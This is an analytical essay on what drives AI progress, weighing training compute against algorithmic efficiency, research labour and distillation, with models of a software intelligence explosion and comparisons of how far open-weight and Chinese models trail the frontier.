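The two companies' losses aren't comparable, because Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) and each smaller piece is easier to predict. The capability figures aren't strictly comparable either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in the public one.

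### Gains from reinforcement learning

The figures for each company show that its models can become more capable with little or no change in pretraining. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Most of that gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its developer strengthens whatever led to success. Scores across the three Claude Sonnet models rose by 10.5 points with no change in loss.

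GPT-4.5 is larger than GPT-4o and has a lower loss than o3, yet it scores 12 points below o3. Mowshowitz attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 to post-training, except for GPT-4.5. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed even when its models drove the speed-up that Epoch AI dated to April 2024.

The results in the table reflect compute as well as algorithms, because reinforcement learning uses compute too. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and all its gains over 18 months came from post-training and from putting more compute into reinforcement learning. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer because they write out long chains of thought. OpenAI both found a new way to use compute and bought chips for it, so the table can't show how much each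 contributed.

Reinforcement learning may itself depend on scale. It works by strengthening a model's successes, so the model must already succeed at a task some of the time, and small models often never do. Forethought's notes cite several studies in which small models stop improving much earlier than large ones, though nobody has measured this dependence as cleanly as Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer.

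Better pretraining has again contributed to AI progress since early 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 has a much lower loss than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scores about 39 points higher. But the same fall in loss doesn't always bring the same gain in capability. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, a fall of 0.028 in loss came with 10 extra points. At that rate, the fall from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have brought about 50 points, but it brought 27. METR also found that the rise in the index sped up far less than the fall in loss did in 2026.

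### Frontier models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP

Kaplan's other disclosure is the most direct evidence against a simple form of (b). Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available. Many of the models took much less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan writes that capabilities have grown mainly through algorithmic progress in recent years. Kaplan thinks that if AI keeps making researchers more productive, a company might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run.

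GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so these models used less than five times as much. If training compute had grown 4.3-fold a year since GPT-4 was trained in 2022, a frontier run in 2026 would use nearly 7 × 10^27 FLOP, about 70 times Anthropic's figure of 10^26 FLOP.

But Nesov replied to backslashN that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's bound is also weak evidence about growth. In early 2025, the company told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below the same threshold (quoted in Willison, 2025). Training compute could have grown several times over since then without crossing it.

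Other companies may also depend more on scale. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-6 Astra used about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Our World in Data. That is 47 times GPT-4's compute, or about threefold growth a year between the two releases. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

The disclosure also affects the older estimates. If outsiders overestimated the compute behind recent Claude models, they also underestimated those models' efficiency gains. Ho's estimate of tenfold a year may be too low for Anthropic, although the error would matter less in a data set covering many companies.

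Anthropic still uses a lot of compute, with a compute budget of nearly $40 billion a year. Almost all of that pays for something other than a final training run of 10^26 operations. At 2023 prices, chips worth about $50 million could perform that many operations in a year at full speed, so the company would need about $150 million worth if they averaged a third of full speed. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning.

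### How scale affects forecasts of an intelligence explosion

Scale-dependent innovations are also a problem for estimates of r, the returns to research. A software intelligence explosion has to run on a nearly fixed stock of chips, so if larger training runs caused some of the measured growth in efficiency, the estimates of r are too high for that case.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this argument but thinks the bias is small. The bias depends on how long compute grows between the discovery of a method and the measurement of its benefit. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a company discovers mixture-of-experts designs when its training runs use 10^22 FLOP, and the gain is only 1.1-fold. By the time its runs use 10^25 FLOP, the gain is fourfold. Anyone who measures the gain then will greatly overestimate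 what the company could have achieved with fixed compute.

Davidson guesses that AI companies instead compare each new generation of methods with the previous one, so compute has little time to grow in between. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so efficiency seems to have risen about threefold. To remove the bias, the company could test the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale of 10^25 FLOP. Davidson supposes that they would match the 2025 methods at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which makes the real gain 2.5-fold.

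Because r depends on the logarithm of the gain, cutting the gain from 3 to 2.5 reduces r by about a sixth, and cutting it from the unrounded 3.3 reduces r by about a quarter. Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2 would fall to between 0.9 and 1.0, which is no longer enough for progress to accelerate. The numbers are made up, so this doesn't show that r is below 1, but a bias of this size could matter when most estimates are so close to the threshold. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the comparison at fixed compute, which would replace the guesswork with data.

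There are also errors in the other direction. Ho notes that some estimates of r assume efficiency grows only threefold a year. Assuming tenfold growth instead, with everything else unchanged, would double r. Forethought adds in its notes that very large training runs may make new kinds of algorithm worthwhile. An intelligence explosion that began after compute had grown much further might then find improvements that would not be useful today.

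### What "mainly compute" can mean

When one cause makes another more effective, no single percentage describes how much each contributed. Suppose a new method is 10 times as efficient as the old one at a company's present scale, and 20 times as efficient at 10 times that scale. If the company adopts the method and buys 10 times as many chips, its effective compute rises 200-fold.

| Order of the changes | Gain credited to the method | Gain credited to compute |
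|---|---|---|
| Method, then chips | 10× | 20× |
| Chips, then method | 20× | 10× |

On a logarithmic scale, compute is credited with 57% of the progress in the top row and 43% in the bottom row, although nothing about the company differs between them. People could therefore cite this company as proof either that progress comes mainly from compute or that it comes mainly from algorithms.

Asking what would have happened with less compute avoids the problem, but the answer depends on which compute a company gives up. Capping the size of a single training run seems to slow progress less than most forecasters assumed. Anthropic's models kept improving below 10^26 FLOP, and Kaplan expects this could continue. The cap would still slow progress somewhat, because methods like the transformer would no longer gain value from larger runs. In Patel and Han's small runs, six years of public improvements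 in data and model design were worth 1.9-fold a year, while developers gained 4.3-fold a year by making their runs larger.

Freezing all of a developer's compute would be a harsher test, because it would limit the experiments that find better data and methods, the reinforcement learning that separates o3 from GPT-4o, and the number of customers the company can serve. No leading developer has worked under such a freeze, so there is no direct evidence of how much progress would remain.

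Proposition (b) is therefore weak as a claim about the size of the final training run, as in Biological Anchors and Davidson's model. It is much more plausible as a claim about a developer's total supply of chips. Even then, spending on chips would be the main driver of progress only if additional researchers, human or AI, couldn't find the same improvements with the chips a company already has.

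## Whether research labour can replace computing power

Suppose an AI company gained a thousand times as much research labour, all of it from AI, but no new chips. Erdil and his colleagues expect a shortage of compute for experiments to hold the researchers back, while Davidson expects them to get far more out of the chips they have. Proposition (a) is much weaker if Davidson is right.

### A production function for research

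Economists often describe how well one input can replace another with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Davidson applies the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour. α is the weight given to compute, and ρ determines the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

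If ρ is below 0, compute and labour are complements, and a fixed amount of compute caps the pace of research however much labour a company adds. If ρ is 0, there is no cap, though extra labour helps less and less. If ρ is above 0, enough labour could replace compute altogether.

Let K, L and Y all start at 1, with α at 0.5. If ρ is −0.2 and labour rises a thousandfold, then 1000^(−0.2) is 0.251, and

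Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.251)^(−5) ≈ 10

With unlimited labour the second term disappears, leaving 0.5^(−5), or 32. The table gives the speed-up for other values.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
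| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no limit |

Davidson treats α as less important than ρ, but α also affects the results a great deal. The ceiling is α^(1/ρ), so at a ρ of −0.2, raising α from a half to two thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6. Two thirds may be the better figure, because α equals compute's share of research spending if a company divides its budget sensibly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models, and most of the rest was compute.

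Even with no ceiling on the speed-up, as at a ρ of 0, a compute share of two thirds means that the pace of research rises only with the cube root of labour, so a thousandfold increase in labour gives a tenfold speed-up. If only labour grows, the returns to research, r, fall to a third of their usual value. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three branches of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Dividing by three gives 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low for progress to accelerate.

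### Davidson's case against a low ceiling

Davidson was replying to researchers at Epoch AI, who had taken a value for ρ from manufacturing. One study of US factories estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. The Epoch researchers concluded that a software intelligence explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. As Davidson presents the argument, research could never go more than about six times as fast as it does now, and would slow down again as ideas got harder to find.

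Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide. The factory studies cover differences in labour per machine of about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands. Over longer periods, businesses also reorganise to use whichever input has become plentiful, and estimates of ρ move closer to 0. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI could reorganise research in days or weeks. That seems optimistic, because a company would have to use scarce compute to test its new way of working.

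Factory studies also measure the effect of having more workers rather than better ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. If that is right, better staff alone would speed up research by more than the ceiling for a ρ of −0.4, without faster thinking or extra hires. But only eight people answered, and none of them has seen a company like that.

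Davidson's strongest argument is that researchers with unlimited time could design each experiment more carefully, stop failing ones early, test ideas on smaller models and optimise every piece of code. A washing-machine factory can't save capital in most of these ways. After talking to AI researchers, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, which puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. He admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

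In the table, a thousandfold rise in labour speeds research up 10 times at one end of this range for ρ and 32 times at the other. This doesn't support Davidson's claim that it matters little where ρ lies in the range until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Overall, he gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the forum version of the essay, estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, while research labour had grown by three or four. The commenter argued that if the two were strong complements, labour would have become so scarce relative to compute that more chips would be almost useless, yet AI companies still wanted more. Companies would also have spent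 a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper, but they hadn't.

Another commenter replied that growth in the two inputs proves little by itself. Compute had become far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies buy more of a cheaper input even when it can't easily replace the other one. Estimating σ requires comparing the change in the mix of inputs with the change in their relative price.

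### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made this comparison for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024. Their method assumes that each company chooses the cheapest mix of research compute and labour. In that case

log(compute per worker) = σ × log(wage / price of compute) + constant

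If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) is 0.7, companies use five times as much compute per worker. If σ is 0, they use the same amount of compute per worker as before.

The baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, was 2.58, which implies that the two are strong substitutes. As compute became much cheaper, companies shifted toward it so heavily that its share of their budgets rose.

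Whitfill and Wu's second model replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford. Researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and a fixed amount of compute allows fewer of these as the runs grow. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest run grows a hundredfold, each such experiment costs ten times more. Companies kept paying for these experiments even as their price rose faster than wages, which suggests that labour couldn't replace them. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

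Data from the same companies and years therefore lead to almost opposite conclusions, depending on whether one assumes that experiments have to grow with the frontier. Whitfill and Wu note that if the baseline were right, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result. That favours the second model, but they don't claim to know which is correct.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because the data contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts include operations and product staff, and many wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Allowing for errors in the data, the 95% range for the second estimate extends to about 0.7, the same as the manufacturing figure.

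The largest gap is in the data on research compute. Whitfill and Wu had one press report, which put OpenAI's research compute at a third of its training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments a company can run therefore never changes in their data. The second estimate depends instead on how headcounts moved with wages, chip prices and the size of training runs, with no separate evidence about research compute.

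The ratio is also doubtful. The shares that Denain and Wu later published imply a ratio of about nine for OpenAI in 2024, rather than a third, and about three and a half for MiniMax. This error could bias both estimates if its size varied between companies or over time, but not if the ratio were wrong by the same factor everywhere. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

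### Whether better software makes experiments cheaper

The production function describes research at a single moment. Over time, better software could increase both inputs, because the same chips could run more AI researchers and more experiments. Davidson says this completely undermines the objection, since the supposedly fixed input would no longer be fixed.

A model of accumulating ideas, in the style of the economist Charles Jones, shows how much depends on this. Take a compute share of two thirds and a ρ of 0:

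growth rate of A ∝ (A^c × K)^(2/3) × (A × L)^(1/3) × A^(−β)

A is again the level of software, and β how quickly improvements get harder to find. K is now the stock of chips for experiments and L the stock that runs AI researchers, both fixed. The exponent c measures how far better software stretches the experiment chips. If c is 1, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of useful experiments, and if c is 0, it adds none. Progress accelerates if

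2c/3 + 1/3 > β

Let β be 0.5. With a c of 0, the left side is 0.33 and progress slows down. With a c of 1, it is 1 and progress accelerates. The two sides are equal when c is 0.25, which means each doubling of software efficiency allows 19% more experiments.

If ρ is below 0, the input that grows more slowly eventually determines the rate of progress, so c has to exceed β. In the example, each doubling of efficiency would have to allow at least 41% more experiments. Complementarity therefore doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, provided that software progress reduces the compute needed per experiment fast enough.

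Epoch AI's earlier paper *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that software progress might not greatly reduce the compute that experiments need, and that simple models would then overstate the case for an explosion. If experiments have to be near-frontier, c is 0 by definition. A test that uses 1% of the compute in the largest run still uses 1% after the software improves, although it now tests a more capable model.

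Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. A commenter answered that the number may not have fallen within any one company. A company that raises its spending on each model from $1 million to $100 million can still spend another $50 million on 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of the main run. Denain and Wu's figures support the commenter, at least for 2024. If OpenAI had put all its other research compute into experiments costing 1% as much as its final runs, it could have run about 940. Progress may therefore have continued because near-frontier experiments stayed plentiful, rather than because researchers could do without them.

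Some discoveries made on tiny models carry over to larger ones. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and developers have since adopted it widely. METR (2026), which gives this example, expects that researchers can also test many improvements to post-training and inference cheaply. But it says developers may have to spend millions of dollars on training compute before they learn the true value of a new pretraining method or another scale-dependent innovation. So c is probably high for some kinds of research and low for others, and an automated company would make the fastest progress on whatever it could test cheaply.

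### Work that has to happen in sequence

More chips wouldn't remove every limit on a large research workforce. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that standard growth models let technology advance arbitrarily fast, given enough researchers. In reality, a robot factory couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers it hired, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, then repeat the process several times.

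Experiments that must run one after another limit how much extra researchers can speed up AI research. If a discovery requires 20 experiments, each lasting a week and each depending on the result of the last, it takes at least 20 weeks. A million AI researchers could plan the next experiment in seconds, but they would still have to wait a week for its results. A second datacentre wouldn't shorten the wait, but faster chips would.

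Researchers working at the same time also have to avoid repeating each other's work. Copies of one AI model can share code and results instantly, which should make them easier to coordinate than people. But they tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

In Trammell's model, effective research depends on whichever is scarcer, research inputs or the technology for dividing up work and recombining the results. Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents is an example of such technology. If this technology improves at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual forecast of an explosion still holds. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than AI technology as a whole, the explosion is slower. If it improves even more slowly, automation may speed up research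 without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Nobody has measured which case applies. Estimates of r can't show it, because the number of human researchers has never grown fast enough to test the limit. Trammell's argument also weakens (b), because a company with ten times the budget would still have to wait for each experiment to finish.

### AI researchers on fixed budgets

In 2026, several groups measured how much AI can achieve with limited compute. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well participants choose experiments and learn from the results. They wrote eight new research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model, and gave each participant 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Participants only proposed and interpreted experiments. The same AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, did all the coding, so programming skill gave no advantage.

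Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt. The expert needed 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. This multiplier had doubled every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that.

On these tasks, better research labour replaced compute. A company whose researchers improved this much could get the same results on the same chips in less than half the time. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that if the trend continued and applied to frontier research, the AI Futures Project's model would give an 88% chance, up from 51%, that improving judgement alone could sustain an explosion.

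There are good reasons not to extend the result that far. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked answers, and 40 chip-hours is tiny by the standards of a frontier company. A speed-up of 2.3 times is also below the ceiling for a ρ of −0.4, so it is consistent with both Epoch AI's pessimistic assumption and Davidson's. Newer models had become much better at saving compute, reaching the experts' scores sooner and sooner, but their final scores improved no faster than before, doubling relative to the experts' about every 15 months throughout.

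In July, METR tested AI agents that had plenty of compute. In six long runs, the agents tried to improve on a recent record in the NanoGPT speedrun, with continuous access to four multi-chip H100 servers. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The best agents, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made real improvements, and on budgets up to about $3,000, they achieved at least as much per dollar as people. Beyond that, human researchers achieved more per dollar, at around $2,500 for each 1% improvement.

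METR thinks the agents wasted many of their experiments, but doubts that a more efficient set-up would have helped them much. The agents seem to have lacked ideas. Compute can't be the bottleneck for researchers who have more of it than they can use well, so the experiment provides little evidence about how better researchers would fare. Later models may not have the same weakness.

Without choosing a production function, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort must rise by about 15% for each point models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index if progress is to keep accelerating with staff and chips fixed. Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026 that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that is 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. They conclude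 that the feedback from better models to research wasn't yet strong enough, though it was getting stronger.

The threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If the figure is instead ten times, which is Ho's best guess, and everything else is unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the same evidence would suggest that the feedback was already strong enough. Uncertainty about past algorithmic progress is therefore enough to reverse the conclusion, even without considering the uncertainty about ρ.

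In their model, how a company divides its chips also matters. One point on the index makes a given number of AI workers roughly 15% to 30% more productive, but research as a whole benefits only in proportion to the share of spending that goes on those workers. To reach the 15% threshold, at least half of all research spending would have to go on running AI. In a company with a fixed stock of chips, some of the chips for this come from experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. It didn't give the starting share, so the new one could still be small, but the company evidently thought AI labour was worth more than some other uses of those chips.

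### Experiments that could settle the question

Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that Ho and Whitfill argued in November 2025 that the debate rested on shaky data and assumptions, and that experiments were the best way forward. The most direct experiment would randomly give some research teams more compute and others more staff, then compare their progress. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed this experiment among the evidence they would like AI companies to produce. They accept that it would be expensive, and suggest using AI agents in place of the extra staff. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

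The managers' answers might not help much. With α at 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress 1.33 times if ρ is −1, 1.40 times if it is −0.2 and 1.41 times if it is 0. No manager could guess accurately enough to distinguish these, and even a randomised trial would need many teams. The differences become obvious only when labour rises tenfold or more. A company can't hire a thousand times as many people for a month, but it could run a thousand times as many AI agents while keeping the budget for experiments fixed. The agents would have to be good enough to use the budget well, or the trial would repeat METR's result.

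Some of the necessary tools exist. *RSIGym* (2026) is a test environment that charges an AI research agent for generating data and for training and evaluating models, and stops the agent when its budget runs out. Experimenters can change the budget and keep everything else the same, which would show how the agent's results depend on compute. To estimate ρ, they would also have to vary the amount of research labour.

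Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time. At some point the extra agents would mostly duplicate each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how far that point could move. The test has to account for improvements getting harder to find as a group makes progress. Otherwise a large group that had used up the easy ideas would look the same as one whose members were hindering each other.

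## What developers with less compute have achieved

No randomised trial has tested how much compute matters, but many developers already work with far fewer chips than OpenAI or Anthropic. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that a large Huawei datacentre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If money for compute decides who can do advanced research, Chinese developers should be far behind.

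These developers' results are easy to misread because most famous examples of cheap AI match capabilities that already exist, which costs much less than being first to a new one. The cost of matching an old capability falls over time, partly because followers can use published methods and learn from the leaders' models, while the cost of being first keeps rising. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. Proposition (a) depends mainly on the cost of being first, since it is about the most advanced research.

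### DeepSeek-V3

The best-known example is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train it on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips, made to comply with US export rules. Meta reported about 31 million H100 chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed, V3 cost $5.6 million to train and Llama about $62 million.

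Most of the saving came from V3's mixture-of-experts design. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion on each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion. Both models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so V3 needed about an eleventh as many operations. The chip-hours differ by the same ratio. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also credits a more compact way of storing the text a model has already read and training the model to predict more than one token at a time.

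The $5.6 million covers only the final training run. It excludes salaries and, according to DeepSeek's technical report, earlier research and test runs. Denain and Wu's figures allow a rough estimate of DeepSeek's total spending on research compute. If the final run took the same share as at MiniMax or Z.ai (22.6% and 12.3%), that total would be $25 million to $45 million.

That was still very little compared with the $5 billion a year OpenAI was spending on research compute. But V3 matched models that other companies had already built, and Meta had probably used more compute than the best methods of the time required. V3 is therefore much better evidence of how cheaply a skilled team could catch up in 2024 than of the cost of building a more capable model.

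### How many months open models trail

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai make most of their models open-weight, meaning they publish the parameters so that anyone with suitable chips can run them. Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed models, which only their developers can run, by finding how long ago the best closed models reached the same scores. The table combines results from *How far behind are open models*, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and a study by the UK's AI Security Institute described in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

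| What the comparison covers | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|
| General capability, October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Public benchmarks, 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks, 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Cyber capabilities, UK institute, August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months |
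| Cyber capabilities, Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The lag is longer on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see. This suggests that some open models do well on public tests because their developers trained them for those tests. *How far behind are open models* argues that the lag in real work is probably longer still, because the large closed companies have more varied data and more feedback from business customers. However, private tests may overstate the lag, because outside companies often host the open models for them, and faulty hosting can lower the models' scores.

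Even the four-month figure may understate the gap, which Epoch AI also measures as 8 points on its capability index. The best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have also lagged US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

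In July 2026, Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). It launched an upgrade in October. But in November the testing company Artificial Analysis published results suggesting that Chinese open models trail by more than people had estimated, according to VnExpress' Vietnamese-language article *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn ước* (2026). DeepSeek had lost its earlier prominence. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* cites tests by a US government centre in which DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, scored 46% on a set of abstract puzzles, while Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, scored 63%.

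Epoch AI's estimates of training compute allow some direct comparisons between closed models and later open ones.

| Closed model | Open model with a similar score | Index scores | Months later | Compute, relative to the closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 142.0 and 142.2 | 3 | 1/8 |
| GPT-5 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 150.0 and 148.2 | 6 | 1/11 |
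| Grok 4 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 147.4 and 148.2 | 7 | 1/86 |

Epoch AI labels its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and Anthropic says outsiders usually overestimate the compute behind its models. But the estimated savings are too large to come from a few months of better methods alone. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, three months of progress gives a 1.8-fold saving, far less than eightfold. The rest must come from errors in the estimates, wasteful training by the leaders, or what the followers learned from the leaders' models.

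The lags also provide a rough test of proposition (b). Suppose a developer uses a tenth of the leader's training compute. If compute were the only source of progress, the developer would trail by as long as the leader takes to increase its compute tenfold, which is about 19 months if that compute grows 4.3-fold a year. If both developers instead have equally good methods, and those methods improve tenfold a year, effective compute grows 43-fold a year and the developer would trail by only about seven months.

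The measured lags are much closer to seven months than to 19, as one would expect if compute matters but good methods spread quickly. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, argues that openness helps Chinese companies stay near the frontier despite their shortage of compute. When a company publishes a successful method, its rivals can skip the experiments they would have needed to find it.

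### How quickly an existing capability gets cheaper

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, based on the cheapest way to reach various scores on five benchmarks at different times. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall.

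The cost of a capability falls fastest when it is new, at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge extra for a new capability until competitors match it. One reader pointed out that investors' money allows AI companies to sell at a loss, so some of the fall may come from subsidies rather than better technology.

Customers don't always save that much. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index from more than 3,000 models and found that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while many customers move to newer, more capable models that cost more to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the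 cost of running frontier models on benchmarks has risen 3-fold to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching any fixed score has fallen.

These are all prices for running models. For training, the most relevant figure is an estimate from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls 16-fold to 60-fold each year. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute.

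In response to the commenter's objection about Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, the author reran the analysis without those two models. The higher figure fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the lower one stayed at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew the claim but still thought 57 to 44 was a large drop from removing two models.

The estimate is still very uncertain. The author's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80% range of twofold to 200-fold. The commenter also expected a fast rate, predicting about a 13-fold fall for one capability level over the following year.

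The next table shows how long followers would have to wait at these rates. The calculation uses 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for the leader's final run, which is Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra. A run of that size would cost about $660 million at the 2025 prices used for Byrnes's estimates. The calculation leaves out later falls in chip prices, which would shorten the waits slightly. The threefold column uses the older estimate for pretraining alone.

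| Follower's budget for its final run | Wait at 3-fold a year | Wait at 16-fold | Wait at 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $66 million | 25 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| $6.6 million | 50 months | 20 months | 13 months |
| $660,000 | 75 months | 30 months | 20 months |

The estimated waits for teams with small budgets are probably too short. If training costs follow the same pattern as running costs, they fall more slowly as a capability ages, and a team with $660,000 has to rely on falling costs for the longest time. The team would also need several times the budget of its final training run for experiments.

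The table holds the leader's spending constant, although training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. Assuming a 16-fold rate, a follower that kept spending $66 million would wait 10 months for the leader's current models, 15 months for models trained a year later, and nearly 21 months for those trained the year after that. The follower could still afford every capability eventually, but it would fall further behind each year. To keep its lag constant, it would have to increase its spending as fast as the leader does.

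### Learning from the leaders' models

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. This can save a great deal of reinforcement learning. Suppose a model solves a kind of problem only once in 1,000 attempts. With reinforcement learning, the developer pays for about 1,000 attempts to get one success to learn from. With distillation, it can buy a correct answer from a model that solves such problems reliably.

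Followers who use distillation spend less partly because the stronger model's developer has already paid for the failed attempts. The MIRI estimate includes these savings on the grounds that developers will normally use existing models to train new ones. It is therefore a reasonable measure of how fast followers catch up, but a poor guide to what it would have cost to reach the same capability without a leader.

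The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a November investigation that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models depends on capabilities extracted from American ones. The committee also recommends penalties for illicit extraction and support for American open models, so its report isn't a neutral source.

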